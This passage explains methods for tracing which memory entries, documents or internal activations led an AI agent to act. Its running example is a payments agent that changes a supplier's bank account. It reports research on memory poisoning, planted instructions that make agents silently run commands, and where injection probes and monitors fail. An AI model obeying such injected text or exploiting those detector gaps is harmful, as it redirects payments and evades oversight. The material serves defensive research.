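According to *MemTrace* (2026), a memory fault can begin when the system creates, updates or deletes an entry, and may surface only when the agent retrieves something much later. Investigators who read a log backwards from a bad payment often miss such faults because they tend to look at the steps just before it. *MemTrace* therefore replaces the timeline with a graph that connects each memory operation to the data it read and wrote. For Friday's payment, such a graph could link the retrieved note directly to the session that saved it, so an investigator could skip the three weeks of unrelated work in between. Diagnosis remained difficult in the paper's tests, even with the graph.

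Yang and colleagues tracked the effect of false instructions across sequences of up to 60 sessions. In four of the memory systems, the effect faded over time. In Letta, which permanently keeps a core section of memory in the context window, the agent still carried out the instruction in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. But Letta's memory was empty at the start of these sequences. When the researchers first filled it with about 50 harmless conversations, the agent never carried out the instruction in a later session. With Memora, the agent carried out the instruction in only 5% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of the sequences. A monitor that sampled only a few sessions from each sequence could easily miss this behavior.

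A false memory can also spread, because an agent that acts on it may save a record of what it did, creating a second entry with the same false content. In the main test with A-MEM, 8% of the sessions that retrieved the false instruction retrieved only later copies of it, and another 32% retrieved both the original and a copy. Therefore, deleting the original note about supplier 417 might not be enough, and an investigator who found only a copy could blame the wrong session.

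Bao and colleagues staged delayed influence through an instruction file. In one session, an agent wrote an instruction into AGENTS.md to run a particular command in response to ordinary requests. The command only printed a word, as a stand-in for something malicious. In a later, independent session, a user made an ordinary request and the agent silently ran the command.

AgentLoupe recorded 126 log entries across the two sessions. It linked the sessions because the file still carried the label of the interaction that had written it. The model that reviewed the record reported a planted instruction, a departure from the user's intent and an unauthorised command, with a confidence of 0.90.

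The content of the instruction indicates that the file caused the command, because it named a command that nobody had asked for and that the agent had no other reason to run. The label alone doesn't show this. For supplier 417, the hidden line and the note give the same account number, so content alone can't show which one the agent used.

### Removing part of the context

Researchers can test directly whether an agent used a memory entry by removing it from the context window and checking whether the action becomes less likely. They call this attribution by removal, and the simplest version, leave-one-out, removes one entry at a time.

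An investigator with access to the model's probabilities can measure the change by calculating how likely the model was to produce the recorded action with and without the memory entry. Otherwise, the investigator has to run the agent many times with and without the entry and count how often it takes that action.

The first method takes less computation but can miss the note's influence. Suppose the agent read the note, wrote "the account on file is out of date", and then made the change. If the investigator removes the note but leaves that sentence in place, the change will still look likely, because the sentence already reflects the note. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes methods that avoid this problem by deleting or replacing an event and running the agent again from that point.

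Leave-one-out becomes slow when there are many entries, so *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes many at once. Much of the later work grew out of this method, which splits the context into sources, usually sentences. The method then makes a few dozen versions of the context, keeping or removing each source at random, and calculates the probability of the original response under each version.

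Finally, ContextCite fits a simple model that predicts the response from the sources present. With *p* for the probability of the response and *v*ᵢ equal to 1 if source *i* is present and 0 if it isn't, the model is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …

The weight *w*ᵢ is the score for source *i*. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. Usually only a few sources matter, so the fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero. This let ContextCite handle a context of 98 sentences with only 32 random removals. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted a prompt injection in the context, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. They used small models from 2024 to answer questions or summarise text, which is much simpler than running an accounts department.

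### Two notes that are each enough

Suppose that the invoice was clean after all, but that the agent had two notes in memory. The first is the false note from three weeks ago. The second is a copy that the agent saved a week later, after retrieving the first during another task. An investigator runs the agent many times with each combination and finds these probabilities of the bank change (all invented):

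| Notes in the context window | Probability of the change |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| First only | 0.9 |
| Second only | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.9 |

On Friday, both notes were present. Leave-one-out gives each note a score of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, because removing either one alone leaves the probability at 0.9. An investigator who relied only on these scores would conclude that neither note had an influence, although together they raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.9.

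The Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors, avoids this mistake. It adds the notes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each adds. If the first note goes in first, it raises the probability by 0.8 and the second adds nothing. If the second goes in first, the credit is the other way round. Each note therefore gets

½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0 = 0.4

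and the two scores add up to 0.8, the full effect of having the notes in the window.

A linear model like ContextCite's also gives the notes equal weight, but its predictions are wrong because a sum of separate effects can't represent two notes that duplicate each other. Fitted to the four combinations without the push towards zero, it predicts a probability of 0.25 with neither note, 0.75 with one and 0.96 with both. The investigator would expect deleting one note to make the change noticeably less likely, but it would have no effect.

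The Shapley value doesn't show whether either of two steps could have caused a failure alone or both were needed. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) discusses the second case, where leave-one-out gives each step the full blame, so its scores add up to about twice the true effect. The Shapley value again splits the blame equally. If the bank change had needed both notes, with a probability of 0.1 for either alone, each note would still have scored 0.4. Deleting one note would then fix the problem, whereas in the original case the company has to delete both. An investigator should therefore keep the table, because its four probabilities distinguish the two cases.

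In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a partial remedy that needs less computation. In addition to leave-one-out, they measure how likely the action is when the model gets only one sentence. An investigator could adapt this by keeping the rest of the context window and including one memory entry at a time. The action would then have a probability of 0.9 with either of the two notes and 0.1 with an irrelevant entry, so both notes would stand out.

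Duplicate causes are probably common in agents with memory, because agents copy their own entries. In Yang and colleagues' main test, 13% to 32% of the sessions that retrieved the false instruction retrieved both an original and a later copy, depending on the memory system. With the refined wording, the range was 20% to 53%. They suggest that several copies may make an instruction look like established practice, so the copies could also strengthen each other's effect.

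### The cost of running the agent again

Suppose Friday's window had 20 entries from memory. Leave-one-out needs 21 versions of the window, one complete and 20 each missing a different entry. Running each version 100 times, or 2,100 runs in total, would measure a probability near 0.9 to within about 6 percentage points. This is practical if each run covers only the step or two before the bank change.

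An exact Shapley calculation requires testing every combination of entries. Twenty entries have 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations, which would take over 100 million runs at a hundred runs each. Shah's software instead samples random orderings of the entries, up to a fixed limit, and reports a confidence interval with each score. An investigator could remove related entries as a group first, then test combinations only within a group whose removal changes the action. Removing both notes about supplier 417 together would have revealed their influence immediately.

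A smaller model can also estimate the scores with less computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) tested this and similar shortcuts and found that smaller models gave scores less faithful to those of the original model. If the provider has withdrawn the model that ran on Friday, a company might have to use a different one, but it would then be measuring how that model uses the note.

The investigator also can't let hundreds of test runs send real money, so the runs need imitation tools that return the same results the real tools returned on Friday. Shah's demonstrations use them too, and don't cover real tools that have lasting effects. Shah also notes that commercially hosted models can give different outputs for the same input even with the randomness setting at zero, so a single rerun proves very little.

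### How often removal finds the right cause

In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,351 recorded runs and labelled the main cause of one action or refusal in each. In some, the cause was a stored memory, such as an instruction that later led an agent to disclose banking records. The cause was usually two to four items before the action, but in one run it was 23 items back.

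Leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first for about 60% of unsafe actions in two of the three sets of runs, but for only 37% of ordinary actions. Another method, which reveals the run one item at a time and looks for the largest jump in the action's probability, ranked it first for 62% of ordinary actions but only 34% of unsafe ones. An investigator doesn't know in advance which kind of case supplier 417 is, so it would make sense to use both methods and be wary if they disagree.

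These percentages measure agreement with labels, which are judgements made by language models and checked by another model and by people. When leave-one-out disagrees with a label, the label may be wrong. The test by Qian and colleagues has the same weakness, because five people chose the correct sentences by reading the runs. Qian and colleagues' method ranked a correct sentence first 94% of the time, compared with 81% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite, but the test covered only eight runs.

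In one of the eight runs, memory led an agent astray without an attacker. A family finance assistant had instructions to be extremely frugal. A user reported that an expensive laptop, bought against the assistant's advice, had helped earn $800. When the user later asked about a $1,000 chair, the assistant recommended it. The method traced the recommendation mainly to the laptop story, which the assistant had retrieved from memory and treated as a general lesson.

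Reading a run without rerunning it seems to work much worse. Shah cites a test in which the best language model judge identified the step responsible for a failure about 14% of the time.

Some of the disagreement may come from asking for a single cause. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) points out that different parts of a run can explain different aspects of one action, such as the choice of tool and the identifier passed to it. The clerk's request explains why the agent was handling supplier 417's invoice, but not why it entered the new account number. An investigator should therefore measure the probability that the agent enters that number, not just the probability that it calls the tool for editing suppliers.

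### When a summary has merged its sources

All of these methods need separate pieces to remove, but memory systems often merge pieces. Suppose that before Friday the system had merged the false note with a genuine one about supplier 417's new address, producing "Supplier 417 has moved and has new bank details." Removing this entry shows how much the merged text mattered, but not how much of the effect came from the false note, because a version without that note was never in the window.

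The merging also hides the two-note problem. If the system had merged the copy into the original as a duplicate, leave-one-out would correctly find that the remaining entry caused the change. But the investigator might trace that entry to only one of the two sessions it came from and miss whatever else the agent saved in the other.

If the company has kept the original notes, an investigator can repeat the merge without the false note, put the new summary into Friday's context window and run the agent again. The model that writes the summary may word it differently each time, which adds another source of randomness, so the investigator would need several summaries and many runs with each. If the memory system deleted the original notes after merging them, this experiment is impossible.

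## What do the model's internal activations add?

Activations can't recover a note that a memory system has merged and deleted, because on Friday the model processed only the merged text. But all the computation that led from the context window to the tool call took place in the activations. Reading them requires the model's weights, so we will assume for now that the company runs its payments agent on its own machines, using an openly published model.

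The company can compute the activations even if it didn't record them on Friday, as long as it saved the exact text of the context window. It can run that text through the same model again without sending any money. This gives thousands of numbers for each token at each layer, which someone then has to interpret.

### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. To build one that detects prompt injection, the company might collect 1,000 context windows that contain an injection and 1,000 that don't, and label them 1 and 0. It runs each window through the model and saves the activations at one layer, often at the last token before the agent's reply. Write *h* for that list of numbers. Training finds a list of weights *w*, one for each number, and a constant *b*, so that

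*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

is close to 1 for windows with an injection and close to 0 for the others. Here *w* · *h* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, and σ is a function that converts any total into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose there were only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 1.5, 0.5 and −1, and *b* was −1. The total would be 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73.

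The company then chooses a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. The usual default is 0.5, but a company with a lot of harmless traffic might choose the level that only 1% of that traffic exceeds. Finally, the company tests the probe on windows that weren't in the training data.

The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the further *h* lies in that direction, the higher the score. Researchers can also push the activations along such a direction to see what the model does.

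### Information that the model may not use

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. For example, a probe might identify the language of an invoice perfectly even if the language had no effect on which account the agent paid.

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained two probes on open models' activations from just before each agent step. One predicts whether the step needs a tool, and the other predicts whether the next tool call is low, medium or high risk. On GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, the tool-need probe was right 75.3% of the time and the risk probe 90.3%.

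The risk figure is less impressive than it looks because 876 of the 987 tool calls in the test were low risk, so a probe that labelled every call "low" would have been right 88.8% of the time. The actual probe correctly classified 49 of the 69 high-risk calls and labelled 17 of them low. The tool-need figure is better evidence, because only about half the steps needed a tool.

But the tool-need probe may not be detecting the model's decision. When GPT-OSS 20B worked through the test tasks itself, it failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one. The probe flagged about 75.5% of these failures, which Tatsat and Shater present as a useful warning of missed calls. In the main test, it flagged a similar share, 74%, of all the steps that needed a tool. If the probe were detecting the model's decision, it should have flagged far fewer of the missed calls. It more likely detects that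 a step needs a tool, which the model can represent without calling one.

The risk probe also did badly on unfamiliar tasks. On a different benchmark, its ratings matched the expected ones only 46.6% of the time. In one share-trading example, it rated all five steps high risk, including a simple account lookup. A payments agent routinely handles accounts and money, so a probe like this might constantly raise false alarms.

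### TaskTracker

TaskTracker, a method from researchers at Microsoft and the CISPA research centre in Germany, checks whether a model's activations change when it reads outside material. *Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) uses "task drift" to mean any departure from the user's instructions caused by outside text, whether or not the new task is harmful.

TaskTracker runs the model on the user's request alone and records the activations at the last token. It then runs the model on the request and the outside document together, and records them again. The difference between the two is the activation delta:

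Δ = *h*(request and document) − *h*(request)

A linear probe then classifies Δ as clean or injected. The subtraction gives the probe a baseline for each request, which is useful because users can ask for almost anything. In most experiments, both runs also included a prompt that told the model to list the requests it was about to carry out. TaskTracker reads the activations before the model writes any reply.

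Abdelnabi and colleagues built a dataset of more than 500,000 examples by pairing questions with paragraphs and inserting an extra instruction into some of the paragraphs. They trained the probe only on ordinary instructions, such as trivia questions, then tested it on malicious requests and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. With the best layer for each of six open models, the AUROC was at least 0.99. (An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

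A harder, private set of about 13,000 examples included very long documents, tool use and subtly worded injections. The probe scored 0.934 on this set without retraining and 0.989 after retraining on similar examples. A commercial classifier trained on similar data scored 0.959.

It is less clear whether TaskTracker detects that a model has adopted a new task or only that the text contains one. In one experiment, the researchers asked a model to summarise old chat conversations, which are full of instructions, and told it more and more firmly not to follow them. They used a small network trained for this purpose to measure the distance between the model's activations before and after it read the conversation. As the warnings grew firmer, the distance fell from 1.15 to 0.54, which is about the same as for clean documents. This suggests the signal depends partly on how the model treats the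 text.

However, the distances were similar whether the models obeyed the injected instructions or ignored them. This may be an advantage for a security filter, because it can catch an injection without predicting whether the attack will succeed. But it severely limits what an investigator can learn. If supplier 417's invoice contained white text, TaskTracker would probably flag the text whether or not the agent acted on it.

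The result also depends on what the first run includes. If the harness had placed the false note in the window with the clerk's request, both runs would include the note, and the subtraction would remove much of its effect. The mix-up with the other firm might also go undetected, because a notice about a change of bank doesn't have to contain an instruction to the agent.

### Tests of related probes

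Later studies have tested related probes, but they haven't repeated TaskTracker's before-and-after comparison on agents. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) argues that TaskTracker's training and test examples came from the same datasets. This seems too harsh, since Abdelnabi and colleagues list several test sources they didn't train on. But the general concern is reasonable, because a probe can learn the peculiarities of a dataset.

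Kale and Vishwanath (2026) report a clear case of this in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. They ran AgentDojo, the simulated test with a banking agent, on six open models. Their probes read the activations at a single moment just before the agent acts.

The probes scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on the standard test, which compares moments when the agent has just read an injection with other moments from the same attacked runs. A classifier trained on seven simple facts about the conversation, such as the step number and the length of the latest tool result, scored between 0.91 and 0.98. It had no access to the activations or the meaning of the text. AgentDojo's injections appear at predictable moments and usually make the text longer, so a classifier can score well without recognising them.

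For a fairer test, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. The median AUROC fell to 0.87. They then trained new probes with clean twins and harmless text in the attack's formatting among the negative examples. These are the median shares that each kind of probe flagged, at a threshold of 0.5, in applications it had seen in training:

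| What the agent had just read | Standard probe | Probe with the added examples |
|---|---|---|
| The same material without the injection | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless text formatted like an attack | 98% | 11% |
| A harmless instruction meant for a person | 90% | 33% |
| An attack in plain text | 98% | 96% |

The new probes are much better, but they still flag a third of the harmless instructions. A genuine letter from supplier 417 might well include an instruction meant for a person, such as "please update your records", so a flag from one of these probes would be weak evidence against the letter.

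Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple classifier on the words in the latest tool result. With the same added examples, it distinguished attacks from clean twins at least as well as the probe. The probe was better at catching attacks in plain text. Its threshold also worked better on new applications, where it caught 82% of successful attacks, compared with 38% for the word classifier. But when they reset the thresholds using traffic from the new applications, the word classifier caught 87% and the probe 74%.

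Activations may therefore help only a little in determining whether a document contains an injection. Someone investigating supplier 417 can find the white text by reading the invoice. It is harder to tell whether the agent obeyed it, and Kale and Vishwanath's labels record only that the agent was exposed to an injection. The probe's scores may be related to obedience, since most of the attacks it missed in new applications were ones the agent had ignored. *DriftNet* (2026) describes another detector, BASIS, which is trained specifically to separate inputs that a model would resist from inputs that would succeed.

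### Where the model's attention goes

Another way to detect an injection is to measure which parts of the text a model draws on. Each layer of a typical language model has several attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the calculation at the current token. Attention Tracker (Hung et al., 2025) is based on the theory that an injection shifts attention away from the user's instruction.

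Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, describe how it works. For each head, let *A*(*I*) be the attention on the user's instruction and *A*(*D*) the attention on the outside data. The head's focus score is

FS = *A*(*I*) / (*A*(*I*) + *A*(*D*))

If a head puts 0.30 of its attention on the clerk's request and 0.10 on the invoice, its score is 0.75. If a hidden line swaps those figures, the score drops to 0.25. Attention Tracker uses labelled examples to find heads whose scores fall sharply during an attack, then averages their scores and raises an alarm if the average is low.

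In Kawasaki and Lee's tests, Attention Tracker worked well on short, single-turn prompts, with an average AUROC of 0.97. On AgentDojo it scored 0.57, barely better than guessing. AgentDojo's tool results are much longer than those prompts, and the focus scores for clean and attacked runs largely overlapped. In one small model, about 42% of the attention heads put a larger share of their attention on the user's request during an attack, the opposite of the shift Attention Tracker is designed to detect.

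Weighting each head separately and training on examples from AgentDojo raised the AgentDojo score to 0.94. With training data from elsewhere, the score was at most 0.65. The exact figures are uncertain because the AgentDojo sample had only 51 cases and the models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, sponsored the work.

A payments agent has to read invoices closely, so attention on an invoice isn't suspicious in itself. Even if the investigator found an attention head that focused on the white text, this would show only that the model had used that text at one point in the calculation, possibly to recognise a trick.

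### Changing a direction to see whether the action changes

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers can change the activations that carry it and see whether the model acts differently. One method is called steering. If *v* is the direction that a probe has found, steering replaces *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

where α sets the size and sign of the push. If the push changes the action in the expected way, the direction can influence the action. A large enough push in any direction might disrupt a model, so researchers should also try random directions of the same size.

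Tatsat and Shater did a more limited test, in which they set selected inputs of the tool-need probe to zero. When they zeroed the ten most important inputs, the probe's answer changed on four of ten steps. This shows which inputs the probe relied on, but they didn't change the model's own activations while it was choosing an action. They say their test is not evidence about what controls the agent's tool calls.

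Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, steered a web agent that sometimes tried to use parts of a page that didn't exist. At each step, the agent received a list of the actions available on a live website and had to choose one. When asked to find a particular Tesla on a car dealer's site, for instance, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list. The agent, which used the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, made this kind of mistake in 32.6% of 2,071 actions.

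A linear probe predicted these mistakes with an AUROC of 0.80 before the agent had written anything. Steering later, when the agent starts to name the page element, corrected 85% of the mistakes and spoiled 7% of the valid actions. Because the prediction and the steering used different probes at different points in the text, the experiment does not show that the early signal caused the mistakes.

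The steering result is strong, but it depended on the prompt's format. When the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a common data format, the probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. The direction therefore depended partly on how the actions were laid out. A company that found a direction for "obeying an injection" in test invoices would need to check that it also worked on an invoice like Friday's.

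Aghzal and colleagues had less success finding the parts of the model or the prompt responsible for the mistakes. Their best attempt at adjusting particular components fixed only 8.9% of the mistakes. They also used activation patching, where they scrambled part of the prompt, then restored the original activations in one place to see whether the original answer returned. This showed that the list of available actions mattered, but not which of its properties caused the mistakes.

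Scrambling the list in steps where the agent had chosen correctly had different effects depending on the agent's history. In about half of these steps, the agent had already used the same page element and could copy its name from the history. The two notes about supplier 417 raised the same problem, so activation patching doesn't avoid the difficulties of removal.

An investigator who can rerun Friday's step would usually do better to delete the white text from the invoice than to look for its direction in the activations. Deletion is simpler and doesn't depend on a probe finding the right direction. If the agent did obey the white text, the activations are more useful for investigating whether the model mistook it for a request from the clerk, or recognised it as part of an invoice and obeyed anyway. EchoLeak left this question open, and deletion can't answer it because removing the text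 would stop the payment in both cases.

Probes may help with this. Kale and Vishwanath cite two studies from 2026 that used probes to show that models represent injected text as having the role it imitates, such as the user's. If such a probe classified the white text in Friday's invoice as a user's message, that would be evidence that the model mistook its source. An investigator could then steer the model towards treating the text as data and see whether it still changed the account.

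### Turning activations into words

A probe can only detect what someone thought to look for. Other methods are meant to describe activations in words, so that an investigator could find something unexpected.

The logit lens is one of the simplest ways to read a model's activations. A model normally converts its activations into probabilities for the next token only after the last layer. The logit lens applies that conversion to an earlier layer, which shows the words that would be most likely if the model stopped there. Aghzal and colleagues used it on their web agent and found that the agent's mistakes often reflected an intention to use elements such as "Search", "Explore" or "Find" that the page didn't have. This plausibly explains the mistakes, but not why the agent was trying to search.

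A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can understand. To label a feature, they typically collect the passages that activate it most strongly and have a language model summarise what those passages have in common.

Tatsat and Shater used such features as the inputs to their probes. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the features that best predicted risk had sensible labels, mostly about passwords and logging in. For GPT-OSS 20B, the top five included "motivation / overcoming challenges" and "coordinates, measurements, data", which have no obvious connection to risky tool calls. The labels may be poor descriptions, or the probe may rely on patterns that happen to accompany risk in its training data. Tatsat and Shater treat the labels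 as aids to interpretation rather than definitive names.

Probes that read the features are also less accurate than probes that read the activations directly. On GPT-OSS 20B, direct probes were right 81.8% of the time about whether a tool was needed, compared with 75.3% for feature probes. *When Benchmarks Lie* found a similar gap in detecting prompt attacks from datasets left out of training, with scores of 0.912 for direct probes and 0.838 for feature probes. Tatsat and Shater accept the lower accuracy because the features give an auditor something to inspect, but that is only worthwhile if the descriptions of the features are right.

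Even that benefit was missing for the web agent. When Aghzal and colleagues applied an existing sparse autoencoder to the list of actions, the features that best separated mistakes from valid actions mostly pointed to unrelated words. They suggest that an autoencoder trained on ordinary text may miss concepts that arise only when a model acts in an environment, such as keeping track of a goal.

A feature's label is a hypothesis about what the feature represents, based on the text that activates it. Suppose a feature labelled "change of bank details" was active just before the agent updated supplier 417's record. That wouldn't show which document the agent had relied on, because all of them mentioned a new account. A feature labelled "instruction from an unknown source" would be more informative, but someone would still have to check whether suppressing it changed what the agent did.

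### Who can read the activations?

A model's developer and anyone who runs an open model can use all these methods. An ordinary customer of a closed model can't, because the service returns text, not activations. *DriftNet* uses only the logged run, so it works on closed models but can't measure what happens inside them.

Developers already use probes as filters because the model computes the activations anyway, so probes take little extra compute. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic runs injection probes on tool results across many of its products. A probe often serves as a first check that passes suspicious material to a slower one, so false alarms waste time. Kale and Vishwanath estimate that, if 1% of tool results contained an attack, their standard probe would send 315,000 of every million results for a second check at the default threshold, while the improved probe would send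 74,000.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes for Google's Gemini models were a useful addition to text classifiers for spotting requests to misuse the model for cyberattacks. Both had difficulty with inputs unlike their training data. The probes classified only the model's inputs and didn't flag runs partway through.

A customer of a closed model could run a smaller open model on the same text and probe its activations instead. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest something similar, using a stable second model for detection so that developers can update the main one freely. If the accounts department tried this on Friday's context window, the second model's activations might reveal the white text in the invoice. They would show how that model reacted to the invoice, but not why the agent changed the account.

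## How can anyone tell that an agent's reasoning was manipulated?

Suppose an investigator reruns Friday's payment without one of the documents, and the agent no longer changes supplier 417's bank account. That would be good evidence that the document caused the change, but it wouldn't show that anyone had manipulated the agent. If the document was a genuine letter from the supplier, the agent was right to act on it. Everything in an agent's context window can influence what it does, and a payments agent needs to use its documents to do its job.

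### Influence and authority

To conclude that a piece of text manipulated an agent, an investigator has to establish that the agent was clearly more likely to take the action with the text in its context window than without it, and that whoever supplied the text had no authority to make the action more likely.

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a payment. A user asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number, so the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The tool's answer has to influence the transfer, because the agent needs the account number. But the user chose Alice, so if text from the same tool leads the agent to pay Mallory instead, that text has overridden the user's choice. In both cases, where the money went depended on text the tool returned.

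An investigator cannot determine who has authority by examining the model alone. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent instructed never to reveal its company's pricing algorithms. The agent should refuse a customer who asks for them, but the same request might be legitimate from an internal auditor. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the company's rules and some knowledge of who was asking. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) argues that anyone who judges an agent's action without this context has misdefined the problem.

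Authority can also be partial. Supplier 417 may tell the company where to send the supplier's money, and the agent may use that information, but the supplier has no authority to tell the agent to skip the company's checks. And a user can give authority to others, for example by telling an agent to do everything on a to-do list that other people can edit.

The mix-up between the two firms shows that the normative part needs careful wording. The other firm's notice changed the action, and that firm had no authority over supplier 417's record, so a mechanical reading would make this a case of manipulation. But the notice only announced the firm's own new account, which the firm was entitled to do. The investigator should therefore ask whether the writer was entitled to say what the text says, whatever the agent made of it. By that standard, the mix-up was a mistake. (If someone had registered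 a firm under a similar name in the hope of causing this mistake, the notice could read exactly the same, and most people would call it manipulation.)

### One sequence of text

An accounts clerk can see that a request came from a colleague and an invoice came in the post. A language model receives both in one sequence of tokens, along with its standing instructions, saved notes and earlier reasoning. The harness marks each part with its role, such as a user's message or a tool result.

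Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these markers. They built role probes, linear probes that estimate what role a model assigns to each token. To train the probes, they took passages from the web and put each one, with its wording unchanged, inside the markers for each of the five roles in turn, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. In ordinary conversations, text inside a user's markers usually also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them might learn the style instead.

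Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening. For passages containing a model's reasoning, the probes gave an average probability of 85% that the text was the model's own reasoning. The average was 83% when they removed all the markers, and 85% again when they marked the whole conversation as a user's message. The markers made almost no difference, so the model apparently identified its reasoning by the way it was written.

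They found the same with text that sounds like a user. Across four open models and 200 real conversations, such text still registered as a user's message with a probability of 76% to 88% when its markers labeled it as coming from a tool.

This confusion also predicted how often agents obeyed a hidden command. In 1,000 attempts, Ye and colleagues hid the same command in a web page and varied the words around it. Agents obeyed 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least as a user's message, and 70% of the time in the group where it registered most. The four models in the probe experiments have 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest commercial models.

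An accurate log can therefore mislead an investigator. The company's trace may correctly record the white text as part of a tool result, even though the model processed it much like a request from the clerk. The agent's reasoning is also less useful as evidence, because the agent can mistake outside text in the right style for a conclusion it has already reached. It might then build on that conclusion without mentioning any document.

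### Tracking where each text came from

The harness can identify where each piece of text came from, even if the model doesn't keep track. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that labels every message, tool result and stored variable. In the simplest version, each label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and combined text is trusted only if every part is.

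A tool call inherits the labels of everything the model had just read, because Costa and colleagues have no precise way to follow information through a model. FIDES can then apply a strict rule, such as refusing any important action with an untrusted label. On Friday, the clerk's request would be trusted but the invoice would not, so the change to the bank details would be labelled untrusted and FIDES would stop it, whether or not the invoice contained white text.

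A label can also be a list of everyone who might have written the text, in which case combining two texts means merging their lists. With all the suspect documents in the window, the label on Friday's change would be

{clerk, sender of the invoice, sender of the old email, other firm}

Provenance labels list everyone whose writing could have influenced an action, but they don't show whose writing the agent followed. They are much better for ruling people out. If the labels are right, nothing written by someone who isn't on the list can have influenced the action.

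The labels may well be wrong when memory is involved, because the label on the old email has to follow its content into the saved note and back into the context window three weeks later. If the harness labels everything in memory as the agent's own work, the email's sender will be missing from the list. Costa and colleagues also assume that the user's messages and the agent's configuration are trustworthy.

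FIDES can shorten the list by keeping untrusted text away from the main model. It stores a tool result in a variable, and the main model passes on the variable's name without seeing the content. If the main model needs information from the content, it can query a separate model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no to whether an invoice's total matches the order. A line hidden in the invoice could make that answer wrong, but it couldn't pass an account number to the main model through a yes or no.

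FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable rules. With GPT-4o and the rules in force, it also completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent, because it hid untrusted text instead of letting that text block later actions.

CaMeL, another design from 2025, goes further by having the agent plan its steps before it reads any outside material. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that no attacks succeeded against CaMeL in their tests, but that it reduced task completion by about 20% and used about five times as many tokens. A payments agent that worked this way would probably plan to read the invoices and pay them. Neither a hidden line nor a genuine letter could add a change of bank details to that plan.

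### Hiding the user's request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the idea that a hijacked agent's next action no longer depends much on what the user asked for. MELON, their detector, therefore runs the agent a second time with the user's request hidden. The second run gets the same tool results, but its prompt only asks for a summary of the material and tells the model to carry out any instructions it finds there. If a tool call in the original run closely resembles one from the second run, MELON stops the agent. It is looking for actions where

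P(*a* | request, tool results) ≈ P(*a* | tool results)

The two runs may reach the same action at different times, because the original agent may finish some of the user's work before it starts on the attacker's. MELON therefore keeps a list of every tool call from the second run and compares each new call from the original run with the whole list.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on 629 attack cases from AgentDojo, using four styles of attack. With GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 80.41% to 68.04%.

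MELON raised false alarms in 9 of 97 harmless runs. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. The user chose to delegate, so those instructions influenced the agent without anyone manipulating it. Zhu and colleagues still regard such requests as genuine security risks, and a company might reasonably forbid them.

Of 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models, 73% worked through the agent's written reply, for instance by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. MELON compares only tool calls, so it could not detect these attacks.

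For supplier 417, MELON would probably catch the white text, because the second run would find the instruction in the invoice and carry it out. It might also stop the agent from acting on a genuine letter that says "please update your records", because MELON detects instructions that work without the user's request, even when the sender is entitled to give them. A letter that only announced a new account would be less likely to trigger it, because the second run would have no instruction to follow.

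### Weakening the commands

AttriGuard does roughly the reverse. It leaves the user's request unchanged and reruns the latest step after a language model has rewritten each tool result to keep the facts but weaken the commands. For example, "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should ..." AttriGuard holds the agent's earlier actions fixed so that the two runs don't diverge for unrelated reasons.

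If the rerun produces exactly the same tool call, AttriGuard allows the call. If the rerun uses the same tool with different details, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task. If the rerun doesn't use that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call.

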